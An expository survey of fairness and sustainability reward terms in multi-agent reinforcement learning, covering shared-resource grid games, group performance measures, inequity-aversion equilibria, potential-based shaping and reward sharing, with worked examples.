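# Fairness and sustainability terms in the rewards of multi-agent reinforcement learning

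## Shared-resource games and the measures of how a group does

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment. Each usually has its own reward, and its actions can raise or lower the others' rewards. If the agents draw on a shared stock that can run out, such as a fishery, or depend on a shared facility that someone has to maintain, training each agent to maximise its own reward often leaves all of them with little reward.

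Some designers add an auxiliary term to each agent's reward to encourage equal outcomes or preservation of the resource. The reward from the game itself is called the task reward. An auxiliary term may lead the agents to cooperate, or it may only teach them to score well on that term. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of the games and of the measures researchers use to describe how a group is doing.

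### Agents that learn side by side

The usual formal setting is the Markov game. It has N agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions, with no need for the earlier history. In research on shared resources the agents mostly see only a window of the map around themselves. Each agent i follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into probabilities over its actions, and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected discounted sum of that agent's own rewards:

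$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i^t\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

The simplest way to train such a group is to let every agent run an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Each agent is then an independent learner, which learns from its own observations and reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each agent its own neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the future reward expected after taking action a in state s. After every step, the estimate moves a little towards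 the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The update does not include other agents' rewards. Those agents affect it only because, as they learn, the same action in the same state begins to have different results. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe this non-stationarity as the main difficulty with independent learning, which often fails to settle on a stable policy.

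A second difficulty, which would remain even if learning went smoothly, is the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when all do so. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3. In a Markov game, cooperating or defecting is a way of behaving over hundreds of steps rather than a single action. Leibo and colleagues therefore trained some policies to be peaceful and others to be aggressive, matched them against each other, and found that the resulting payoffs again had the shape of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

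Perolat and colleagues give the standard economic explanation for why agents exhaust a common stock, which is that each agent keeps harvesting as long as its own share of the damage is smaller than its gain. As an invented example, suppose that picking an apple now reduces later regrowth by three apples, and that twelve agents share this loss evenly. The picker gains one apple and loses a quarter of one, while the group has a net loss of two. A single far-sighted agent cannot fix this by holding back, because the others will take what it leaves. The problem comes from sharing the stock, since Perolat and colleagues found that one agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably.

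The same arithmetic discourages agents from contributing to a public good. If an agent spends time on maintenance that lets four more apples grow, and ten agents share them, the agent gets 0.4 of an apple for time in which it might have picked a whole one. Each agent therefore does better by leaving the maintenance to others.

Delay makes both problems worse for a learner. An agent gets the reward for picking an apple immediately, but the damage appears many steps later, mixed with the effects of everyone else's actions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) treats this as an obstacle separate from the conflict of interest: agents have to connect a present choice with a distant loss, and they learn to do so by trial and error, slowly and with many mistakes.

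### Harvest, Cleanup, Gathering and Coins

Most experiments on auxiliary terms use a few small grid-world games. In three of the four games below, agents move around a map and earn 1 point for each apple they collect, usually in episodes of 1,000 steps.

In **Harvest**, the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 1% chance of regrowing an apple if there are one or two apples within two squares, 5% if there are three or four, and 10% if there are more. With none nearby, nothing regrows, so a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents also carry a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps, though neither agent loses points directly. In the version that Hughes and colleagues built, apples regrow more slowly, and the beam takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from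 the one it hits. Returns can therefore be negative, which invalidates the usual measure of equality.

**Cleanup**, also from Hughes and colleagues, is a public-goods game. Apples grow in an orchard, and a river elsewhere on the map fills with waste. At each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste accumulates, and none grow at saturation. (The formula in the paper's appendix has apples growing faster as waste accumulates, which is presumably an error because it contradicts the main text and would remove the dilemma.) Each episode begins with the river saturated, so no agent can eat until one leaves the orchard to clean. In the original game, an agent loses only time by cleaning. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) subtracts 1 point for each use of the cleaning beam, so an agent that cleans often can finish an episode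 well below zero.

In **Gathering**, a game from Leibo and colleagues, an apple comes back a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it, so the agents cannot exhaust the supply. Two hits from an agent's beam remove a rival for a while, and the attacker has the apples to itself in the meantime. Agents cooperate by not attacking each other. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained became more aggressive when apples were scarce or when hits removed a rival for longer. The original game had two players. Gallego runs it with ten and brings apples back after 25 steps.

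**Coins** has two players, red and blue, and coins in the same two colours. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses a 5×5 board. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players grab every coin they can and split them evenly, each coin gives a player a one-half chance of gaining 1 point and a one-quarter chance of losing 2 (when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour). The expected score is therefore zero, which *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) also gives for two greedy players. Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfish agents, trained on their own points alone, learned to grab every coin, while their cooperative agents, trained on the sum of both players' points, learned to take only their own colour.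 In test games, pairs of selfish agents averaged 2 points each and pairs of cooperative agents averaged 68.

Later versions of Coins use a smaller board. On a 3×3 grid, cooperators can average at most a third of a point per step, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). The version in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) has edges that wrap around, one coin of each colour on the board at all times, and episodes of 16 steps. Scores from different versions of Coins are therefore not comparable, nor are scores from different versions of Harvest or Cleanup.

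### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

A single agent's return tells little about a group. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for the purpose, and most later papers have adopted at least some of them. Let an episode last T steps, and let $R^i$ be agent i's return, the total task reward that it collects in the episode. Write W for the sum of all N returns and $D=\sum_i\sum_j|R^i-R^j|$ for the sum of the gaps between them. Let $t^i$ be the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward, and let K be the number of steps that agents spend in time-outs, added up over the whole group. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over episodes, the four measures are:

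$$U=\frac{\mathbb{E}[W]}{T} \qquad E=1-\frac{D}{2NW}$$

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t^1+\dots+t^N}{N}\right] \qquad P=N-\frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{T}$$

Efficiency, U, is the total task reward the group collects per time step. Perolat and colleagues describe it as an average over players, but their formula divides by the number of steps, not the number of agents, so a larger group can have a higher U even if no agent collects more. Four agents that collect 10 apples each in 1,000 steps have a U of 0.04.

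Equality, E, is one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here the coefficient is the average gap between two agents' returns, divided by twice the average return.

Sustainability, S, is the average time step at which agents collect positive reward. If agents collect apples evenly over 1,000 steps, S is close to 500; if they eat everything early and then starve, S is much lower. S depends only on when rewards arrive, not on how many there are, so it can be misleading.

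Peace, P, is the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents and no attacks, P is 12. If each hit takes an agent out of play for 25 steps, forty hits in a 1,000-step episode remove 1,000 agent-steps and lower P to 11. Hughes and colleagues instead use P for the number of waste cells that agents clean in Cleanup.

### Equality by hand

E is the measure that designers most often want to raise, but it captures equality less well than its name suggests. If four agents have returns of 40, 0, 0 and 0, three pairs differ by 40. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 6 × 40 = 240. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so E is 1 − 240/320 = 0.25, even though one agent receives everything. The table applies the same calculation to other groups.

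| Returns | Total | Sum of gaps | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 240 | 0.25 |
| 5, −3 | 2 | 16 | −1 |
| −1, −3 | −4 | 4 | 1.25 |

The top two rows get the same score although one group has ten times as much as the other, because E depends only on proportions, not on the total. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports a Cleanup run in which every agent cleaned and none ate. E was 1.00, a perfect score, although U was −2.87, which for ten agents over 1,000 steps is an average loss of 287 points each.

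The third row shows a smaller defect. E is 0.25 rather than 0, even though one agent has everything. If no return is negative, E cannot fall below 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten. Replacing N with N − 1 in the denominator rescales E so that it is 0 when one agent has everything, whatever the size of the group. Without that correction, E should not be compared across groups of different sizes.

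Negative returns distort E more. With returns of 5 and −3, the gap between the agents is large compared with their small positive total, and E falls to −1, far below the expected range of 0 to 1. With −1 and −3, the total is negative, so the fraction changes sign and E rises above 1. When the total is negative, more inequality raises the score, so returns of 0 and −4, which have the same total, give 1.5. E is also unstable when the total is near zero. Two Coins players with returns of 3 and −2 have an E of −1.5. If each loses one point, their returns become 2 and −3, and E rises to 3.5 even though the gap is the same. When the total is exactly zero, the expected result for two greedy players, E is undefined.

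Gallego reports negative values of E for Cleanup, with an average of −3.06 for one set of policies and a lowest value of −15.9. These low figures reflect real inequality, since some agents lost reward by cleaning while others ate. But the size of a negative E is not proportional to the degree of inequality, and a single run as low as −15.9 can greatly lower an average. Where fines or cleaning penalties can push returns below zero, the individual returns, or at least the return of the worst-off agent, are a better guide than E.

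### What a measure is for

A researcher can use one and the same measure in different ways, and how far to trust a high score depends on which. Perolat and colleagues only reported theirs. Their agents trained on apples alone and nothing in the training pushed E or S up or down, so a change in either was evidence about what the agents had come to do. (A researcher who tries fifty settings and publishes the one with the best E has put some pressure back in, through selection.)

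A designer can also add a measure to the reward. Hughes and colleagues subtract a penalty from each agent's reward when its recent earnings differ from those of the others. This penalty is related to E, but it applies to each agent separately at every step, whereas E describes a whole group at the end of an episode. Once such a term is in the reward, every update pushes the agents to raise it in any way the game allows. Here one would expect to see Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised.

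The newest practice is to show the measures to whoever revises the agents' behaviour between rounds. The reviser could be a human engineer, but in Gallego's experiments it is a large language model, which writes the agents' policy as a Python program, receives the program's scores, and writes a new version. The model is instructed to maximise reward per agent and is given U, E, S and P as information. Any pressure on E therefore depends on how the reviser interprets its value.

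However E is used, it can rise for very different reasons. Suppose that four agents start at 40, 0, 0, 0 and, after a change in training, divide up the map and collect 12 each. E rises from 0.25 to 1 and the total from 40 to 48. If the extra 8 come from the way the agents now share the map, this is a coordination gain, a rise in the group's total task reward that comes from a change in how the agents act together. Suppose instead that the successful agent learns to stop picking and all four finish with 1. E again rises from 0.25 to 1, but the total falls from 40 to 4. This is a degenerate strategy, a learned behaviour that raises the auxiliary score but leaves the group no better off, or worse off.

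A pure transfer, from 40, 0, 0, 0 to 10, 10, 10, 10, doesn't fit either description well. The total is unchanged, so there is no coordination gain, but three of the four agents are better off, and a designer who values equality for its own sake has got what she wanted. It seems fairest to call it just redistribution.

The total return, U, can rise without better coordination. It rises when each agent merely gets quicker at walking to apples, and its reported value rises if a study counts the auxiliary payments as part of the return. To establish a coordination gain, a study has to compute U from task reward alone, compare it with U from the same training without the auxiliary term, and examine the agents' behavior, for instance by counting how much waste each one cleans.

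## How an added term changes the game the agents play

A designer who adds an auxiliary term trains each agent on a sum. If $r_i^t$ is agent i's task reward at step t, $f_i^t$ is the auxiliary term and w is its weight, the agent learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t + w f_i^t$$

The learning algorithm treats this sum like any other reward, with no distinction between points from apples and points the designer added. The map, the actions and the way the environment responds stay the same, but the payoffs change, so the agents are playing a different game.

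If independent learners settle, they tend to settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. With an auxiliary term, they settle at an equilibrium of the modified game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original. Economists describe human fairness in the same way. *Translucent Players* (2016) summarises the best-known model as one in which people play a Nash equilibrium of a modified game where they care about equity as well as money. The effect of a term therefore depends on which equilibria it adds, removes and leaves alone. In a game with two players and two actions, anyone can work this out by hand.

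### Inequity aversion in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The model comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people in laboratory games sometimes share and sometimes do not. For two players with task payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, player i's utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

The weight α sets the penalty for being behind (disadvantageous inequity) and β the penalty for being ahead (advantageous inequity). Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is at most α, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. Only one penalty applies at a time, so the formula splits in two:

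$$\text{ahead: } U_i = (1-\beta)x_i + \beta x_j \qquad \text{behind: } U_i = (1+\alpha)x_i - \alpha x_j$$

An agent that is ahead gains when its partner gains. An agent that is behind gains when its partner loses.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma like the earlier one, but with 5 instead of 4 for a lone defector.

| Agent's action | Partner's action | Task payoff | Payoff with inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
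| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 − 5β |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −5α |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

When both agents cooperate, each gets a reward of 3. An agent that defects while the other cooperates gets 5 − 5β, where 5β is the penalty for being ahead. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, or β ≥ 0.4. Below that value, an agent gains by defecting.

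Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of α and β. The penalty is zero whenever the agents' payoffs are equal, whether high or low, so two defectors incur none. If one of them switches to cooperation, its payoff falls from 1 to −5α, and raising α only lowers that payoff further. More generally, any equilibrium of the task game that gives both players the same payoff remains an equilibrium under any inequity penalty, because a player that deviates cannot gain task reward and may also incur a penalty.

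With β above 0.4, then, the agents face a coordination problem. There is a good equilibrium and a bad one, and each agent should do whatever it expects the other to do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays better only when

$$p > \frac{1+5\alpha}{5\alpha+5\beta-1}$$

With α and β both at 0.6, p has to exceed 0.8. For any values in Fehr and Schmidt's range, it has to exceed two-thirds. An untrained agent that acts at random cooperates only half the time. If two such agents each shift towards the action that currently gives more reward, both would end up defecting, even though mutual cooperation is available. A designer can choose values outside the range that Fehr and Schmidt thought realistic for people. With α at 0 and β above 0.6, the required p falls below one-half, and the same two agents would learn to cooperate.

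Other social terms can remove the bad equilibrium. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even without an added term. Its agents lose reward when they believe that a partner has received less than the partner expected. If those expectations are higher than the payoff from mutual defection, and the agents are sensitive enough to guilt, mutual cooperation is the only pure equilibrium. This penalty compares the partner's payoff with a standard that mutual defection does not meet, whereas inequity aversion compares the two players only with each other.

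### When waste or attack pays

For an agent that is ahead, the weight on its own payoff is 1 − β. If β is above 1, that weight is negative, and the agent can raise its utility by throwing reward away. This is called levelling down, because it reduces inequality by making the better-off agent worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose two agents have rewards of 6 and 1, and β is 1.2. The richer agent's utility is 6 − 1.2 × 5 = 0. If it discards 5 points, its utility rises to 1. Equality, E, rises from 0.64 to 1, but the total reward falls from 7 to 2 and the poorer agent still has 1.

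Fehr and Schmidt exclude β ≥ 1 because they find it very implausible that a person would throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead, but a programmer can set β to any number. Above 0.5, an agent that is ahead would rather give a point to its partner than keep it. That is harmless, but many of these games have no action for giving. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, however, an agent can easily lose a point by firing its beam at empty ground.

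The penalty for being behind can make attack profitable. Since a hit in that version of Harvest costs 1 point and takes 50, an agent that fires at a richer target who stays ahead changes its own utility by

$$-(1+\alpha) + 50\alpha = 49\alpha - 1$$

so attacking pays once α exceeds 1/49, or about 0.02. Fehr and Schmidt give the general rule that a player who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the opponent at least (1 + α)/α dollars. With α at 4, the opponent needs to lose only 1.25.

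If the target's lead, g, is less than 49 points, the hit puts the attacker ahead and brings in the other penalty. Attack then pays if αg > 1 + β(49 − g). Hughes and colleagues report their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a two-player game with those weights, a lead of a single apple is enough, because 5 is more than 1 + 0.05 × 48 = 3.4. (Their games had five agents and averaged the penalty over the other four. That raises the threshold for attacking an agent who stays ahead, but it remains below 0.1.)

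Above the same threshold, the term can also keep agents firing at each other. Suppose two agents with equal scores fire at each other and each loses 51 points. If only one holds its fire, it saves 1 point but ends up 49 behind, so when α is above 1/49, neither gains by stopping. In the task game, either would. The term therefore adds an equilibrium in which the agents keep harming each other, and because their losses are equal, neither is penalized.

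A willingness to attack can also support cooperation. Suppose that after a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agent with the lower payoff may fire once, which takes 1 point from itself and 50 from the other agent. Let α be 5 and β 0.05 again. A lone cooperator has 0 against 5, for a utility of −25. Firing changes the payoffs to −1 against −45, for a utility of −3.2, so it fires. Defecting against a cooperator now leads to a payoff of −45 instead of 5, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though β is far below 0.4. A selfish agent's threat to fire would not be credible, because it would lose a point and gain nothing. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, because nobody fires when payoffs are equal, and an agent that switched to cooperating would end with a utility of −3.2 instead of 1.

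The penalty depends only on the size of the gap, so the incentive to fire is the same whether the richer agent has left all the maintenance to others or is just better at finding apples.

### When only some agents carry the term

If one of the two players is selfish and firing is impossible, both defect. The selfish player defects whatever the other does, so the inequity-averse player gets 1 by defecting and −5α by cooperating. Fehr and Schmidt find that in larger groups, under certain conditions, one selfish player can also stop everyone else from contributing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about equity.

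When agents can fire at each other, one inequity-averse player can be enough to make both cooperate. Suppose one player has α = 5 and β = 0.5 and its partner is selfish. The averse player does not want to exploit a cooperator, because 5 − 2.5 is less than 3. If its partner exploits it, it will fire, because firing raises its utility from −25 to −23. The selfish partner therefore gets 3 from cooperating and −45 from exploiting, so it cooperates. So β affects the behaviour of the agent that has it, while α can also change what other agents do. This fits Fehr and Schmidt's finding that a few inequity-averse players can sometimes give a selfish majority a reason to contribute. It also fits Hughes and colleagues' results with trained agents, where the penalty for being ahead worked only when many agents had it, but the penalty for being behind worked when one agent in five did.

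### Reward now or reward so far

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has one payoff to compare. In a game of 1,000 steps, a designer has to choose between comparing what the agents earned on the current step and comparing their totals so far, and this choice can matter as much as the weights.

Suppose two agents take turns picking apples, one on odd steps and the other on even steps. Their totals are equal after every second step. If the term compares only the current step's rewards, one agent is always ahead by 1, so each agent loses β once and α once over every pair of steps, even though the arrangement is fair. This comparison also ignores earlier rewards, so an agent that took 100 apples early on and then stopped counts as equal to one that never had any.

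Comparing running totals avoids both problems but makes the term much stronger, because the agent is penalized for the same gap on every step. An agent that is 10 apples ahead for 100 steps accumulates a penalty of 1,000β. With a discount factor of 0.99, throwing away one point early in a long episode avoids about 100β in later penalties if the agent stays ahead, so it becomes worthwhile once β exceeds 0.01 rather than 1. The α threshold for attacking an agent that stays ahead also falls, from 1/49 to about 1/4,900. Under a momentary comparison, by contrast, an agent that fires at a partner who has just picked an apple gains only if α exceeds 1 + 48β.

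In the games of Hughes and colleagues, agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Fading weakens the multiplication but does not remove it, so a β of 0.05, which would be a small weight in a one-shot game, has a larger effect in these games. The value of 0.4 derived above applies only when the agents compare final payoffs once.

### Shaping that keeps the equilibria

There is one kind of added reward that is guaranteed not to move the equilibria. Reward shaping is the practice of adding reward to make learning faster, and it can easily go wrong. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, refer to experiments with a bicycle-riding agent, which earned a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop to collect the bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy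 Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. In their alternative, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for each move from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that moves to a state of higher potential gets a bonus, and it pays the bonus back when it leaves. Over a whole episode, with γ discounting each later payment, the terms cancel in pairs:

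$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has zero potential, the discounted sum of the potential-based shaping rewards over an episode depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

Devlin and Kudenko extended this to several agents. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, each agent's best response is the same with shaping as without it, so the Nash equilibria are also the same, however many of the agents receive the extra reward. Their follow-up, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), showed that the potentials may even change during training, as long as the shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the agent visited it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*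 (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved the converse, that any shaping reward of another form may change the equilibria of some game.

Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 experiment used a game in which one agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch, where the two agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they do not. Agents learned to coordinate on the 10 in 72% of cases without shaping, and in every case with potentials that favoured coordination. When the potentials favoured the mismatch, the agents learned neither to coordinate nor to mismatch, and took the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when they received a bonus of 30 for doing so that did not have the potential form, because this raised the reward for a mismatch from −10 to 20, above the 10 for coordinating.

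Potential-based reward shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, which limits its use in social dilemmas. The only equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so no potential can make cooperation stable. A long game such as Harvest may have better and worse equilibria, and potentials could steer agents towards a better one, but they cannot add new ones.

Equality penalties generally do not have the potential form, because they reduce an agent's reward according to the size of a gap and never restore it. A designer could convert one by setting the potential to minus β times the current gap in total reward. An agent that pulls 10 apples ahead would then lose about 10β in reward as the gap opened and regain it as the gap closed, or at the latest when the episode ended and the potential returned to zero. After discounting, the losses and gains would cancel, so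 the agent would have no lasting reason to avoid getting ahead. *MARS-RA* (2026), which uses changing potentials to reward agents for their contributions to a team, cites earlier work showing that any reward can be rewritten as a changing potential. This is useful for a team that only needs to learn faster, but an equality term rewritten this way would leave mutual defection exactly as stable as before.

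Lu and colleagues' result means that a designer who adds an equality penalty has no general guarantee that the game's equilibria will stay the same, and has to check the game at hand. Some equilibria can survive the penalty, as mutual defection does in the case shown above.

### Paying agents a share of each other's reward

A designer can also change the equilibria by giving each agent part of what the others earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study contracts in which every agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, the reward after the exchange is

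$$r_i' = s\,r_i + (1-s)\,r_j$$

This is the formula for an inequity-averse agent that is ahead, with 1 − s in place of β. When the agent is behind, the weight on its partner's reward stays positive here, but inequity aversion makes it negative.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if s is below 0.6. If its partner defects, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if s is below 0.8. Once the agents give away more than 40% of their rewards, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The penalty for being ahead also had to reach 0.4, but mutual defection remained an equilibrium under that penalty.

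Coins shows the same contrast. A player who takes the other player's coin gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. With reward sharing, taking the coin is worth s − 2(1 − s), which is negative if agents keep less than two-thirds of their own reward. An inequity-averse agent that is ahead also leaves the coin if β is above one-third. But if it is behind and would stay behind after taking the coin, the coin is worth 1 + 3α to it, compared with 1 to a selfish agent.

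Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only if the outcome with the highest total reward is dominant, meaning that each agent does best by playing its part whatever the others do. Some earlier work uses a weaker standard, under which that outcome only has to be an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion with β above 0.4 meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one. The stronger standard seems right for independent learners, because they cannot agree on an equilibrium in advance.

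The largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while resolving the dilemma measures how severe the dilemma is. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is 75%. In larger groups, it depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues consider a ring of players in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives 3 to one neighbour. If every player divides the rewards it gives away equally among all the others, the share each can keep falls as the group grows, to 60% with three players and 25% with ten. If each player gives rewards only to the neighbour whose action affects it, each can keep 75% in a ring of any size. They find the smallest sufficient transfers with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, but the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of players, and the method needs a complete table of payoffs, which nobody has for Harvest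 or Cleanup.

When agents share rewards, the total they train on still equals the total task reward, so it can be used to measure their performance on the task. This is no longer true once a designer subtracts penalties. But heavy sharing can make learning harder. When every agent keeps 1/N of its own reward and shares the rest equally, each trains on the group's average. Hughes and colleagues report that simply optimising group reward works badly because of the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent collects reward for the others' work and has little reason to learn to do its own.

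Sharing rewards also fails to resolve some games. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing can make all three such outcomes equilibria, but because it treats the players identically, it cannot determine which one should defect. Unequal transfers can determine this if the players decide beforehand who will defect.

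Resolving a dilemma also doesn't settle what is fair. In another example from Willis and colleagues, one player's payoffs are three times the other's, so mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3. The smallest transfers that resolve the dilemma leave both with 6. Willis and colleagues point out that the player with the larger payoffs could reasonably object, and they describe other transfers that keep the payoff ratio at three to one with almost no loss in the total.

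## Equality penalties that produced cooperation

The two-player calculations show which outcomes are stable, but not whether agents that learn by trial and error will find the good ones in a game of 1,000 steps. Hughes and colleagues began this line of work by adding inequity aversion to the rewards of agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Cooperation improved in both games, but in Cleanup the gain came from the penalty for being ahead, and in Harvest mostly from the penalty for being behind.

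### Comparing agents that earn at different times

In a group of N agents, the reward has to compare each agent with all the others, and it has to do so at every step, although the agents rarely earn anything on the same step. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a running score for each agent, called a trace. At each step, the old trace shrinks by a fixed factor and the new task reward is added to it:

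$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second factor that the designer chooses. Agent i then trains on its task reward minus two penalties, which depend on the traces:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t-e_i^t,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t-e_j^t,0)$$

(The paper prints $e_j$ in place of $e_i$ in the last term, evidently a misprint.)

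Suppose five agents have traces of 12, 4, 4, 2 and 2. An agent with a trace of 4 is behind one agent by 8 and ahead of two agents by 2 each. Averaged over the four other agents, its shortfall is 2 and its lead is 1, so it loses 2α + β on that step. An agent can incur both penalties at once only when there are more than two agents.

When two agents take turns picking one apple per step, comparing their rewards on the current step alone gives a gap of 1 on every step. If instead one agent picks an apple on every odd step and the other never gets any, the gap is 1 on odd steps and 0 on even steps, which averages one-half. A penalty based on this gap would therefore be twice as large for the fair arrangement as for the unfair one.

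Traces correct this. Hughes and colleagues do not state their value of λ, but *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses traces in the same two games. It multiplies the old value by 0.975 at each step, so a reward loses half its weight in about 27 steps. At that rate, the gap between the agents who take turns settles at about 0.5, while the gap between the agent that takes everything and the one that gets nothing settles at about 20.

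The same factor shows roughly how much the traces strengthen a small weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking an apple while ahead of everyone else adds about 29β to an agent's present and future penalties. At the β of 0.05 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, this is about 1.4 points, more than the reward for the apple. If their traces fade at a similar rate, an agent with a secure lead is better off leaving the next apple, as it would be in a one-shot game with β above 1.

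### Cleaning in one game, fines in the other

Hughes and colleagues first confirmed that Cleanup and Harvest are both social dilemmas. They trained some agents that could not clean in Cleanup and some that could not pick apples in sparse areas of Harvest, then compared what a cooperator and a defector each earned as the number of other cooperators varied. In both games, agents earned more when they all cooperated than when they all defected, yet they still had a reason to defect.

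In the main experiments, five agents play together. Each sees a 15 × 15 window of the map and every player's trace. They learn by asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another predicts future reward. When an action leads to more reward than predicted, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Each agent learns from 24 copies of itself playing in separate copies of the game. The baseline, the same algorithm without the penalties, fails to reach a good outcome in either game. The paper shows its results as learning curves and has no table of final scores, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

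Hughes and colleagues informally call the penalty for being ahead guilt and the penalty for being behind envy. In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them cleaned large amounts of waste throughout, and the group's total return rose well above the baseline. This is a coordination gain because the total counts only task reward, the baseline differs only in lacking the penalty, and the count of cleaned waste shows what the agents did differently.

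In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by eating fewer apples or by cleaning, which lets more apples grow for the others. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents soon learn to clean through trial and error because cleaning removes the penalty for being ahead fastest. In Harvest, this penalty, called guilt, brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it. An agent's lead there depends on which apples happen to be nearby, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a noisy measure of whether the agent is harvesting too much.

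In Harvest, one envious agent in a group of five was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. The fine comes just after the overharvesting, so the other agents can easily learn what caused it. Total return, apples eaten and sustainability all rose much more with envy than with guilt.

However, Hughes and colleagues describe the method as grossly inefficient because fines use up so much of the extra harvest. Each hit takes away 51 points, so twenty hits cancel the value of more than a thousand apples. A study that counted only apples would miss this loss.

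In Cleanup, envy did not help. A fine can reduce an agent's reward for staying in the orchard, but it does not make cleaning more attractive, and an agent that has never cleaned still has to discover that cleaning helps.

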